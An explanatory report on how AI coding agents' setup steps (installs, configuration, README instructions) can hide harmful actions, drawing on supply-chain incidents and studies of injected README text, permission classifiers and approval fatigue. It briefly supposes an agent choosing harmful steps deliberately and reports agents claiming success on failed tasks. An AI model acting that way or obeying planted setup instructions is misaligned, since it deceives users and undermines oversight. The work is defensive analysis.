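# Setup and Prerequisite Steps as Cover for Malicious Agent Actions

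## What does an AI agent do when it sets up a project?

Most software depends on packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published for reuse. Before anyone can run or change a program, they have to install its packages, and often also adjust settings, add system libraries and follow a page of instructions. Developers increasingly give this preparation to AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to do things like run commands and edit files. A setup step is any action that prepares for a task by installing something, configuring something or meeting a stated prerequisite.

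Setup steps are a security problem because they run strangers' code with the user's permissions, and because people and models rarely examine them closely. An attacker can hide a harmful action by presenting it as a prerequisite, and an agent pursuing a goal its user did not set could do the same. Attacks on package installation are older than AI agents, but an agent can now read the instructions and run the commands in the user's place.

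### Agent, model and harness

An agent has two main parts, a model and a harness. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness is the program around the model. It runs the model's tool calls and determines which of them need approval. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming work. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the pairing as "models that reason and tools that act".

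*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a cycle that begins when the harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This continues until the model stops requesting tools, which can take hundreds of calls for a single user request.

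When the model reads a file, the file's text enters the same prompt as the user's request. Bolin gives the example of a README, the document that introduces a project. The prompt format labels this text as tool output, but the model still has to decide which parts to act on. This is difficult with a README because the user usually wants the agent to follow the installation instructions, regardless of who wrote them.

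### A harmless setup, step by step

Suppose a developer has copied a small Python project from the code-sharing site GitHub and asks an agent to read its files, create an environment, install the dependencies and check that the main module loads. Bagmar and Saraf (2026) gave agents nearly this request in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* to test how they handle misleading setup documents. Every step runs with the developer's permissions unless a sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs, limits them. The last column of the table applies to Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user.

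| Step | Who wrote the content | Code that may run | Who sees the step in auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the README and manifest | The project's authors and contributors | None | Nobody approves the read; an automatic scan checks the incoming text |
| Create an environment | The makers of the language tools or base system | Those tools | The classifier |
| Resolve dependencies | Package publishers | Usually none, though some source packages run code to report their own dependencies | The classifier, which by default allows declared dependencies |
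| Install them | Package publishers, most of them unknown to the user | Build code and install scripts | The same single review, since one command usually does both |
| Edit configuration | The agent, often following the README | None at once | Nobody, for most files in the project folder |
| Test the result | The project's authors and the package publishers | The project and every package it loads | The classifier |

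The agent starts by reading the README and the manifest, which lists the project's dependencies (the packages it needs). Some projects also include a file of instructions for agents, such as CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's Claude Code loads at the start of every session. Any contributor whose change the project accepted may have written a given line in these files.

Next the agent creates an environment. For a Python project this is usually a virtual environment, a folder with its own set of packages, so that two projects can use different versions of the same package. It gives no protection, since code inside it can read whatever the user can read. Bigger projects need more than a virtual environment. *DeployBench* (2026), a test of agents on research software, lists system libraries and GPU drivers among the things an agent must get right, and installing these often takes administrator rights.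 *EnvPilot* (2026) describes an agent that first selects a base image, a ready-made system to build on, which someone else may have made.

The agent then runs a package manager, a program such as pip or npm that finds, downloads and installs packages from a registry, the server that holds them. PyPI is the main registry for Python. The package manager first resolves the dependencies, which means choosing versions that work together. The packages in the manifest have dependencies of their own, and these indirect dependencies usually far outnumber the direct ones. Bagmar and Saraf cite an earlier finding by Zimmermann and colleagues that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

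A lockfile makes installation repeatable by recording the exact version of every dependency and usually a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Python's pip can refuse any package without a recorded hash. pip's *Secure installs* explains that the hash has to be stored locally because one that arrives from the registry with the package doesn't protect against tampering. Even a correct hash shows only that the file is the one the lockfile's author recorded, so if that file was harmful, installing from the lockfile will install the same harmful file.

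Other people's code usually first runs during installation. According to pip's documentation, an install by default makes no checks against remote tampering and involves "running arbitrary code from distributions". Veracode's *Python Package Installation Attacks* explains that pip only unpacks a wheel, which is a prebuilt package, whereas a source package can run code while pip builds it. Even a single source package among the indirect dependencies can therefore run code during the install.

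JavaScript packages can carry install scripts, which are code that runs during installation. Some packages need them to compile a component for the machine they are on, which npm's *scripts* documentation calls the only valid reason for a package to define its own install or preinstall script. Until recently, npm ran install scripts automatically. Version 12, which became generally available in July 2026, runs a dependency's install scripts only if the project explicitly allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). The list of allowed scripts is in the project's manifest, so a developer who copies the project also copies its maintainers' approvals.

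Editing configuration can mean copying a sample settings file, filling in a database address or setting where pip looks for packages. A setting can determine which code a later command fetches or runs, though editing it looks harmless compared with running an install command. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) describes how a configuration file inside a dependency fetched through Git, the version-control program, could make npm run a different program instead of Git, even for users who had turned install scripts off. Version 12 prevents this by blocking Git dependencies unless the user allows them.

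Last, the agent checks that the setup worked by importing the main module or running the project's tests. Importing a Python package executes code in it, so a package that ran nothing during installation can still run code a few seconds later, with the same permissions. Blocking install scripts therefore offers limited protection.

Setup often fails in practice. *EnvAgent* (2026) reports that on a benchmark of 54 repositories, Codex and Claude Code produced 23.5 working environments on average, against 43.5 for a system built for the task. When a step fails, the agent reads the error, changes a version or adds a package, and tries again. The agent chooses these extra steps itself, because no document lists them in advance.

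### Who sees a setup step

In manual mode, once the usual arrangement, Claude Code asks the user before most file edits and shell commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* set 14 August 2026 as the date for new sessions on several paid plans to begin starting in auto mode, and later versions extended the default to every plan. Codex is stricter about downloads. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it runs commands on the user's machine without network access by default and asks before running one that needs it, although users can send those requests to a reviewing agent instead.

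According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the classifier by default blocks commands that download code from the internet and execute it directly, but allows the installation of dependencies declared in a manifest or lockfile. Both kinds of command can run a stranger's code. The second kind is allowed because the dependencies are declared in a manifest, which came with the project.

The requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier include the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. Hostile text in a file therefore cannot influence the classifier directly, but the classifier also has to assess an install command without the README that led to it. A person approving the command by hand has a similar difficulty, because a command to install everything in the manifest does not name the packages.

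### Why setup code can usually read the user's credentials

A program usually runs with the permissions of the user who starts it. The harness runs as the user, so the package manager it starts has the user's permissions, and so does any install script the package manager starts. The script can open the user's files, including any that store access keys. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* defines the agents it examines as ones that act with the same access as the signed-in user.

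Programs also receive credentials through environment variables, which are named values passed on by whatever started the program. Vaughan (2026) notes in *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy*, a guide for practitioners, that every command Codex runs inherits these variables from the user's shell. They routinely contain cloud credentials, database addresses and keys for online services. A package gets access to these values by default.

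Harnesses can narrow this access, but the defaults leave gaps. On a developer's machine, Codex's sandbox limits where commands can write, but it lets them read files of secrets unless the user marks those files as unreadable. In the cloud version of Codex, setup runs in a separate phase with network access and any secrets the user has configured. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent's phase begins and keeps that phase offline by default. This protects the secrets from the agent's later actions, but code that runs during installation still has access to both the secrets and the network.

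### Three properties of a safe installation

Bagmar and Saraf describe setup as a chain of delegation. The developer relies on the agent, the agent takes a command from the project's files, and the package manager fetches code that then runs on the developer's machine. Nobody along the way compares the package with what the developer meant to install. For an installation to be secure, they argue, three properties must hold for every package:

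- *Authentic*: the package comes from a trusted registry and not from a server that an attacker controls.
- *Intended*: its name matches what the developer needs. A typosquat, a package whose name imitates a known package's name, fails here, as does any other plausible but wrong name.
- *Safe*: the requested version has no known unpatched vulnerability.

A package can have one property and lack another. A typosquat on PyPI comes from a trusted registry but is the wrong package, while an outdated release of the right package may fail only on safety. Checking each property takes different knowledge. Someone has to decide which registries count as trusted, and a company's private registry may look as unfamiliar as an attacker's server. The project's files may be the only record of what the developer intended, and an attacker could have edited them. Known vulnerabilities are the easiest to look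 up because public databases list them, yet none of the four harnesses that Bagmar and Saraf tested checked for them automatically before an install. The agents in their tests were far better at noticing wrong names than untrusted sources or vulnerable versions.

The three properties are necessary but not sufficient. If an attacker takes over a genuine package and publishes a harmful release on its official registry, the release comes from the trusted source, has the intended name and has no reported vulnerability until someone discovers the problem.

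### Four origins of harm

Harm during setup can come from the package, the written instructions, the configuration file or the agent itself. One attack can combine several of these, as when a README points the agent to a malicious package, but each has to be checked in a different place.

If the harmful code comes from a package, every document in the project may be accurate. The code sits in something the project depends on, perhaps an indirect dependency that the project's maintainers have never looked at, so reading the README more carefully would not help.

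A written instruction can do harm even if the project contains no malicious code. Bagmar and Saraf model an attacker who changes only the project's setup documents, so that the agent installs the wrong thing. Instructions also reach agents through bug reports, proposed code changes and skills (folders of instructions, often with scripts, that give an agent a new ability). Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when someone places instructions to a model in content that it reads while doing a task. The attacker never talks to the model directly and relies on the harness to deliver the text.

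Misleading setup documents are a borderline case under that definition. Text hidden in a file and addressed to an AI model is clearly injection. But an installation line with the wrong package name would mislead a human reader too, and a filter that searches for commands aimed at an AI would miss it. Both work the same way inside the agent, because outside text enters the prompt and shapes the next tool call.

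Unlike instructions, configuration files take effect even if the model has not read them. If a settings file adds an untrusted registry, pip will use that registry when the agent runs an ordinary install command. A single file can belong to more than one category. For example, a Python requirements file normally lists packages but may also contain a registry address.

The fourth origin is the agent. It may pick a package from memory and get the name wrong, or add a dependency that the task does not need. Bagmar and Saraf ran a small control for wrong guesses with a project whose documents named no package, and all seven models inferred the correct name every time. The package was well known, so the result is weak evidence about obscure packages. An agent might also choose a harmful step deliberately. Anthropic's rules for the classifier partly address this origin. In the wording quoted on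 software developer Willison's blog, the permission to install declared dependencies does not cover package names that the agent chose. It also lapses if the agent has modified the manifest during the session, because otherwise an agent could declare a package of its own choosing and then install it.

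## What have attacks on package installation shown?

Attackers were exploiting package installation years before AI agents began installing packages. In July 2018, someone took over a maintainer's account, which had the right to publish new versions of eslint-scope, a popular JavaScript package. The attacker released a version whose install script tried to send the user's files to a remote server (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019, *Small World with High Risks*).

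A package's install script runs for everyone who installs the package, whereas most of the package's other code runs only if another program calls it. A project may never call much of the code in its indirect dependencies. Install scripts often run on developers' machines or on build servers, which install, test and publish software automatically. These machines often hold the credentials needed to publish more packages.

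### Four kinds of attack

An attacker has to get a harmful package onto the victim's machine and then get its code to run. Typosquats, dependency confusion and hijacked maintainer accounts can deliver the package, and install scripts can run its code.

A typosquat works when someone requests the wrong package name. The wrong name can come from a typing mistake, a copied tutorial or a language model that invented it (Nesbitt, 2025). Many wrong names are plausible guesses rather than misspellings. For example, Python code imports the scikit-learn package as sklearn, and a deprecated placeholder package named sklearn still received about 1.8 million downloads in one month of 2026, according to Bagmar and Saraf. The placeholder is harmless and directs people to install scikit-learn instead.

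Dependency confusion means getting a package manager to install a public package in place of a private one with the same name. Many companies keep internal packages in a private registry, and their package managers check both that registry and the public one. Willison (2021) points out that when pip is given an extra registry, it checks both and installs the copy with the highest version number. The attack doesn't require a mistake by the victim. According to Malwarebytes' *Researcher's audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021), the security researcher Alex Birsan demonstrated the method on 35 companies, including Microsoft and Apple, and earned $130,000 in rewards for reporting it.

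An attacker who hijacks a maintainer's account can publish a harmful version of a package that people already use. Zimmermann and colleagues explain that npm does not require a published package to match any public source code. An attacker with the maintainer's npm login can therefore release code that never appears in the project's GitHub repository. Sometimes attackers gain control of a package without stealing an account. In the 2018 attack on event-stream, a package with about 1.5 million downloads a week, the attacker asked the original developer for permission to take over maintenance.

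### How often harmful packages act at installation

Nikolai Tschacher, a student at the University of Hamburg, tested typosquats on real users for a bachelor's thesis in 2015 and 2016. He uploaded about 200 packages to PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the Ruby package registry, under names that users might enter by mistake. *Typosquatting in package repositories* (Edge, 2016) reports that each package sent basic information about the machine to Tschacher's server and warned the user that they had probably installed the wrong package. Over two phases totalling about two months, machines at 17,289 distinct internet addresses contacted the server. Most had installed a package from PyPI, and 43% of the installations ran with administrator rights.

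Bagmar and Saraf report this result as 45,334 installations in two weeks, but that number counts requests to the server. Tschacher, quoted in Nuclear Monster's *Typosquatting Package Managers* (2016), explains that pip ran each package's setup file twice.

Zimmermann and colleagues used npm data up to April 2018 to measure how many people could carry out such an attack from the inside. By then the average package had only 2.8 direct dependencies, up from 1.3 in 2011, but brought in about 80 packages when indirect dependencies were included. The estimate of 79 trusted packages and 39 trusted maintainers comes from the same data. They found 391 maintainers who could each affect more than 10,000 packages, and calculated that 20 maintainers acting together could reach more than half of the registry.

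*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) provides the best early evidence on packages used in real attacks. It analysed the code of 174 malicious packages published between November 2015 and November 2019. Of these, 56% ran their malicious code on installation, 43% when a program used them and 1% when someone ran their tests. None of the RubyGems packages did so on installation, so the share among npm and PyPI packages was about 71%. Typosquats made up 61% of the set. The packages stayed available for a mean of 209 days and a median of 67 days before anyone publicly reported them.

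The sample has weaknesses. Ohm and colleagues identified 469 malicious packages but could obtain the code of only 174, because registries delete malware when they find it. About 90% of the packages fell into 21 groups whose members shared code or depended on one another, so the percentages reflect the habits of fairly few attackers.

*What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (Zahan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) compared malicious packages with ordinary ones. In a snapshot of npm from June 2021, 2.2% of packages had an install script. Of 3,635 packages that npm had removed as malicious, 93.9% had one. Finding an install script therefore multiplies the odds that a package is malicious by roughly 43 (93.9 / 2.2).

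Most packages with install scripts are still harmless, because malicious packages are rare. If one package in a thousand were malicious, a package with an install script would have only about a 4% chance of being malicious. When Zahan and colleagues searched install scripts for suspicious terms, only 11 of the 74 packages they found were malicious. The 93.9% figure may also be too high, since it covers only malware that npm had caught, and npm may have been better at catching malware in install scripts than elsewhere.

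### torchtriton, December 2022

In December 2022, the Linux nightly build of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, depended on torchtriton, a package that the PyTorch team kept in its own registry. Someone published a package with the same name on PyPI. PyPI took precedence, so people who installed the nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December received the stranger's package instead (PyTorch, 2022). The team found out on the afternoon of 30 December. The stable version of PyTorch did not use torchtriton.

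The fake torchtriton package contained a program that collected environment variables, keys for logging in to other machines and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and sent them to an outside server. Bagmar and Saraf write that it took data from anyone who ran the standard install, but the PyTorch team says the program ran only when something imported the package, which PyTorch did not do by default. The security company Wiz (2022) reports that the package's creator denied malicious intent and said they had deleted the data.

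Of the three properties of a safe installation, only authenticity failed. The package had the name that PyTorch intended but came from the wrong registry. Checking only whether the registry was trustworthy would have missed this, because most Python developers trust PyPI. Catching it would have required knowing which registry this particular package should come from. A victim could have seen a PyPI address in pip's output, but most of PyTorch's other dependencies also come from PyPI, so the line would hardly have stood out.

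### Shai-Hulud, September 2025

Shai-Hulud was a worm, a self-replicating program, that spread through npm packages. It began with hijacked maintainer accounts. When someone installed an infected package, an install script searched the machine for credentials and sent them to the attacker. If it found an npm login, the worm published infected versions of the packages the victim maintained.

GitHub, which runs npm, received a warning on 14 September 2025, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. The security company Socket publicly disclosed the attack the next day, according to CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025). Neither account gives the time of the first infected release.

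CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, reports over 500 affected packages, while CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025), published the same day, reports over 180. The larger number may count versions, since Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks*, a news summary, gives 195 packages and more than 500 malicious versions.

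For the first victims, all three properties appeared to hold, as they do whenever an attacker takes over a genuine package. A developer who compared an infected version with the previous one could have noticed an added install script, but npm then ran such scripts automatically. A second wave later in 2025 was harder to spot. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) reports that the worm now adjusted version numbers to make infected releases look like routine updates. It also changed its behaviour when it detected that it was running on a build server.

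### axios, March 2026

Axios is a JavaScript package that programs use to send requests over the web. It has over 100 million downloads a week, and 174,000 other npm packages depend on it, according to Datadog Security Labs. On 31 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions from the lead maintainer's account. They were available from 00:21 to 03:25 UTC.

The attacker had gained access to the maintainer's computer by deceiving the maintainer. According to the maintainer's account, which Solar Designer (2026) forwarded to a security mailing list in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, the attacker used impersonation, a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting.

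The attacker added one dependency to axios, a typosquat of a known encryption package, and left the axios code unchanged. The dependency was there only so that its install script would run, which downloaded a program that gave the attacker remote control of the machine. The security company Endor Labs searched all 86 files in the malicious axios release and found that none of them used the dependency.

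The property that failed here was intention, but at a level users rarely see. Users asked for axios and got it from the official registry. The wrong name was that of a dependency they had not asked for, listed in the manifest of an axios release that appeared to come from the real maintainer. Checking the names in the user's own manifest would not have revealed it.

There were warning signs outside the user's project. Endor Labs notes that an automated process that npm can verify had published every legitimate 1.x release, whereas someone published the malicious one by hand. Willison (2026) adds that the malicious versions had no matching release on GitHub. Checking after installation was much less useful. According to the United Nations University, the installed folder then contained a clean manifest with no install script, and npm's audit command reported nothing wrong.

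The number of victims is much harder to estimate than the package's popularity. If downloads were spread evenly over the week, about 1.8 million would fall within three hours, but many of those would have been for an older version required by a lockfile.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

A week before the axios attack, someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that gives programs a common way to call many language models. LiteLLM has over 95 million downloads a month, according to the Mozilla.ai article *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to a publishing credential exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran while preparing its releases.

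Accounts differ on how long the versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC on 24 March. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* gives the same start time but says PyPI quarantined the package at 13:38, almost three hours later. lilMONSTER, a security consultancy that summarises PyPI's report, gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, and more than 119,000 downloads. Several hours seems more likely, especially since LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the package before 16:00 UTC to check their machine.

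The malicious code stole credentials, and it did not need an install script. One of the versions contained a startup file that Python executes every time it starts, even if no program imports LiteLLM, as Schneier (2026) reports in *Python Supply-Chain Compromise*. Pip only had to unpack this file, and the next Python program the user started would run it, so PyPI's description of the malware as running on install is not strictly accurate. The delay might be only a few seconds, but blocking install scripts would not have stopped the attack.

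As with Shai-Hulud, all three properties appeared to hold. The package on PyPI did not match the project's source code, which was the clue to the attack. It did not affect people who installed LiteLLM directly from its GitHub repository or used the official container image, which fixes the versions of its dependencies.

Both of the 2026 attacks ended within hours, whereas Ohm and colleagues found that earlier malware lasted a median of 67 days. Attacks on very popular packages are probably discovered sooner because so many people install them. Waiting periods, which make a package manager ignore releases that are only a few days old, rely on this quick discovery. It does not help people who have already installed the package, because their credentials may be stolen within seconds.

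### What carries over to agents

An agent that installed axios at 1 a.m. on 31 March would have run the attacker's code, just as a person would have. This kind of attack works without deceiving the model, so a better model does little to prevent it unless the model or its harness inspects the package before installing it.

A harmful written instruction is different because it works only if the model acts on it. The result depends on the model, the rest of the prompt and what the harness allows. Evidence from package attacks shows what happens once an installation has started, but not how often models follow such instructions.

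An agent is less likely than a person to mistype a package name, but it will copy a mistake that someone else made. Bagmar and Saraf found tdqm, a misspelling of the Python package tqdm, in over 960 requirements files on GitHub. An agent told to install everything in one of those files may install the misspelled package.

Agents may also be more exposed than developers to attacks that last only a few hours. An agent that builds a new environment for each task downloads packages far more often than a developer who keeps the same one for months. If no lockfile fixes the versions, each installation can pick up a release that is minutes old. This is an inference, because none of the accounts of the 2026 attacks distinguishes agents from people. However, LiteLLM lists agent frameworks among the software that could have installed the malicious versions as an indirect dependency.

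An agent can check things that few people would look up, such as whether a release has matching source code. Callum McMahon, who reported the LiteLLM malware to PyPI, used Claude to help confirm it, and Claude found the malicious file in a fresh download (Willison, 2026). But McMahon already suspected the package and asked Claude about it. An agent that is busy setting up a project has no such cue to check, and if it had looked after the axios installation, it would have found a folder that looked clean.

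Blocking install scripts, as npm 12 now does by default, would have stopped the install-time code in Shai-Hulud and axios on users' machines, but not the code in torchtriton or LiteLLM, which ran when someone used Python afterwards. Attackers can also combine harmful packages with files meant for agents. Microsoft analysed another npm worm that runs code before installation and can use stolen GitHub credentials to add Claude configuration files to other people's repositories.

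## Why do people let setup steps pass?

Few people look for a matching release on GitHub before they install a package like axios. They want to get on with another task, and setup produces more text than they can read. Setup also fails so often that an error gives them little reason for suspicion, and many odd-looking commands turn out to be necessary.

### Setup is a means to another end

Developers usually set up a project in order to run it or change it, and once it works, they have little reason to review the setup steps. *Process-level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* presents a benchmark of README files with deliberately added errors. The paper assumes that engineers typically follow the README first and look for causes only when something fails. It does not measure this, but if the assumption is right, a harmful step that causes no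 error will usually get no attention.

Developers also tend to see maintaining dependencies as a distraction. *Do Developers Update Their Library Dependencies?* (Kula, 2017) reports that 69% of surveyed developers whose projects had vulnerable dependencies said they had been unaware of them. Developers described updating as extra effort and added responsibility.

Claude Code users seem to examine the goal more closely than the steps. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its requests for permission for individual actions. Safety probably explains only part of the gap, because people also reject a plan when they would prefer a different approach.

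### Few developers read the code they install

*Trusting code in the wild* (2024) surveyed 285 developers who work on packages for the Rust programming language. Only 24% said they always or often review the incoming code before adding or updating a package. Some wrote that projects have too many indirect dependencies to review everything, and others that they trust the community and its tools to keep packages safe. The true share is probably lower among developers in general, because respondents reported their own habits and the survey went only to developers who had worked with at least five others in the Rust community.

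Many reviewers rely on a contributor's reputation instead. About half of those surveyed said it always or often affects how carefully they review a change. But they did not know the contributors well. Project records showed 1,375 pairs in which a respondent had collaborated with a contributor, and respondents reported working directly with the contributor in only 18% of them. The records counted two people as collaborators if they had changed the same file within 30 days, so some of these pairs may never have talked.

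JavaScript developers mainly choose packages that are well documented, popular and free of known vulnerabilities, according to a survey of 118 developers in *What are the characteristics of highly-selected packages?* (2022). These criteria are sensible, but they do not help against a hijacked release. Developers may also underrate typosquatting. Respondents in *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026) ranked it seventh of eight threats, although most of the malicious packages that Ohm and colleagues collected were typosquats.

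Reading every update would be a huge job because many packages release updates often, as Imtiaz and Williams (2022) point out in *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*. They examined the latest ten updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries, looking for evidence that someone other than the author had reviewed each change. Only 9.0% of the packages had full review for every update. Developers who skip the review, assuming someone else has done it, will often be wrong.

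### Lockfiles and setup logs are too long to read

In principle, a reviewer could spot an unexpected new package in a project's lockfile. *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (2025) reports interviews with 15 developers about whether they do this. All five who used JavaScript found their lockfiles too long and hard to read. A Python developer said that reviewing lockfile changes was annoying and not very valuable. None of the 15 paid attention to the hashes, which they trusted the package manager to check.

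Installation is also hard to follow. One of the developers described npm's output as "a wall of text" that leaves the user unsure what happened and why.

The developers who used Go or Cargo, Rust's package manager, did not complain about readability. One said that the file listing their Go dependencies usually fits on one screen. Two Cargo users regenerate the lockfile themselves when someone proposes a dependency change, then compare the results. One of them gave possible malice as a reason. This is weak evidence because there were only 15 interviews, but it suggests that people skip reading lockfiles largely because of how package managers write them.

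Agents add to the volume of commands to review. In *DeployBench*, the five models ran between 75 and 179 commands per task on average, often chaining several into one call. One model averaged about 115 commands in about 10 calls per task, so someone approving each call would have had to judge about 11 commands at a time.

Reading the agent's final summary instead is risky. Of the 181 failed runs in *DeployBench*, the agent ended 102 itself, and in 60 of those it reported success. These agents had tested the wrong thing or tested too little, but they were not hiding anything. A summary from such an agent could easily leave out a harmful step as well.

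### Failures are routine and repairs look odd

Agents often fail at setup, so an error followed by an unfamiliar command may not stand out. *SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) gave an agent called OpenHands a bare Linux system and asked it to get software running. The agent succeeded on 38.9% to 57.4% of the tasks that involved setting up a repository. Compared with what an efficient human would have done, 38% to 89% of its actions were unnecessary. Someone watching such an agent would get used to seeing actions with no clear purpose.

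Agents have improved since then. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness that saves its progress after each stage of setup and returns to an earlier stage when something breaks. With a newer model, it solved 90.7% of the same benchmark's 54 repository tasks in at least one of three attempts. Single attempts succeeded 68.5% to 75.9% of the time, and about 62% of the successful runs needed at least one repair. Successful runs also included failures on the harder tasks in *DeployBench*, where 74 of them had 463 failed commands in total, or about six each.

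Most repairs happened at stages that bring in or run other people's code. Li and colleagues found that installing the project's dependencies and preparing its tests accounted for 65% to 94% of repairs across four benchmarks.

The cause of a failure may lie far from the error message. Li and colleagues describe an agent that installed version 17 of Node, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, without any error. Seven steps later, the project's web interface failed to start because it needed an old hashing method that this version no longer supported. The right repair was to replace Node. A user who saw only the command to replace Node would struggle to tell whether it made sense.

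Some legitimate setups are much stranger. Five of the *DeployBench* tasks required the agent to build its own Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. To get a program from 2011 running, one model wrote a 52-line compatibility file and changed eight other source files. A user also cannot learn one normal procedure and look for departures from it, because the steps differ even between projects built with the same technology (*EnvBench*, 2025).

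A mismatch between a package and its source code, like the one in the LiteLLM attack, can also be harmless. Imtiaz and Williams found that 20.1% of the updates they analysed contained at least one file that was missing from the source repository. The build process had generated some of these files, and others had been included by accident. A developer who investigated every mismatch would therefore find that most were harmless.

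### Fifteen readers missed a planted instruction

In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice harmful instructions in README files. They planted instructions that would leak private data, most of them worded to fit in with the rest of the document. Fifteen participants each reviewed three README files and marked any sentences that needed clarifying, revising or removing. The task description did not mention security, because the researchers wanted to know what people would notice in an ordinary review.

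Nobody identified a planted instruction in any of the 45 reviews. In 53.3% of them, the participant did not comment on the planted text. In another 40%, the participant criticised only its grammar or phrasing. In the remaining 6.6%, the participant expressed a vague sense that something was inappropriate or dangerous but did not point to the instruction.

The paper's conclusion that people cannot detect these instructions under natural conditions is too strong for this evidence. The participants were 23 to 30 years old, mostly graduate students, and from one European university. Even if 18% of such people could spot a planted instruction, about one in twenty groups of 15 would contain nobody who did. The participants also had nothing at stake, since they were not going to run the commands on their own machines. Kao and colleagues call for a study with professional developers and one in which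 participants know to look for suspicious text.

The study still resembles a common situation, since a maintainer who receives a proposed README change will probably read it for clarity, as these participants did. An automatic filter may not help much, because the rule-based scanners that caught most of the planted instructions also flagged most of the harmless installation files.

### Approval fatigue

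When a harness keeps asking for permission, users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic. Users also start 25% of interactive sessions in a mode that skips permission checks.

If nearly all permission requests are harmless, approving nearly all of them is correct, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. To find out whether people notice the harmful ones, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

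Fatigue explains part of this result. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Setup usually comes early, when users are most attentive, but it can be long enough to tire them by itself. The agent that Li and colleagues tested took about 51 steps per task with the newer model, so a user who approved each step would reach 50 prompts in a single setup.

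But about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even at the start of a session, which fatigue cannot explain. The testers may have cared less than usual because they were working in a study environment, not on their own projects. They may also have expected the vendor to keep them safe. Anthropic published the study to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Still, the effect is large, and the command was openly dangerous. A harmful command disguised as setup would probably be even harder to notice.

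### ClickFix and the necessary command

Real repairs during setup often follow a pattern of problem, solution and command. *EnvPilot*, an agent that learns from earlier setups, stores each lesson in this form. In one example, a build tool fails because a library is missing, and the command installs the library.

ClickFix is a fraud that imitates this pattern. The victim sees a fake error, update or verification check with a command that the attackers disguise as something the user must run to complete the action (Microsoft, 2026). The victim then copies the command into a terminal and runs it. Security Boulevard's *Huntress, Microsoft Detail the Continued Popularity, Evolution of ClickFix Attacks* (2026) describes a variant called CrashFix, in which the attackers crash the victim's browser and then offer a command to repair it. Because the browser really did crash, checking whether the problem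 is real does not expose the fraud.

The method is common. VPN Central's *New ClickFix campaign uses Windows Terminal to launch Lumma Stealer* cites figures from Microsoft's security experts showing that attackers gained entry through ClickFix in 47% of the attacks the experts notified customers about, and through phishing in 35%. Microsoft's latest *Digital Defense Report* (2026) still lists ClickFix-style deception among attackers' heavily used methods.

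These numbers show that enough people comply to make the fraud worthwhile. The share who comply is unknown, because nobody counts those who see the fake error and close the page. The numbers also don't separate developers from other computer users. Developers know more about what a command can do, but they also copy commands from installation pages as part of their work, so the request may seem less suspicious to them.

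### Do people do worse than agents?

None of this evidence shows that people are worse than agents at noticing a harmful setup step. Testing that would require people and agents to set up the same project with the same planted step. Kao and colleagues studied both, but the people reviewed the text for clarity while the agents carried out its instructions.

The study of paid testers comes closer, because Anthropic also ran the same 1,053 dangerous commands past auto mode's classifier, which blocked 89% of them. But the classifier only checks for dangerous actions, while the agent doing the setup is trying to finish a task, much as a person would be. The classifier's result is therefore little evidence of how that agent would act. The classifier also did worse on real mistakes, missing 17% in Anthropic's test on 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic conceded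 that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

The objection is therefore right about the comparison between people and agents, but if people approve most dangerous commands, a permission prompt is a weak safeguard during setup however well agents do. The comparison matters more for deciding what to hand over to agents. A developer may know that a certain package should come from the company's private registry, or that the project has never needed a particular tool. An agent has that information only if someone has written it down where the agent will read it.

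## How often do AI agents notice a harmful setup step?

How often agents notice a harmful setup step depends on the type of fault. When Bagmar and Saraf planted faults in small software projects and asked agents to set them up, the agents caught 89% of the wrong package names before installing anything. The agents caught about a third of the untrusted sources and never refused a version with a known vulnerability. The same model could catch a fault in one harness and miss it in another.

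### Twelve projects with planted faults

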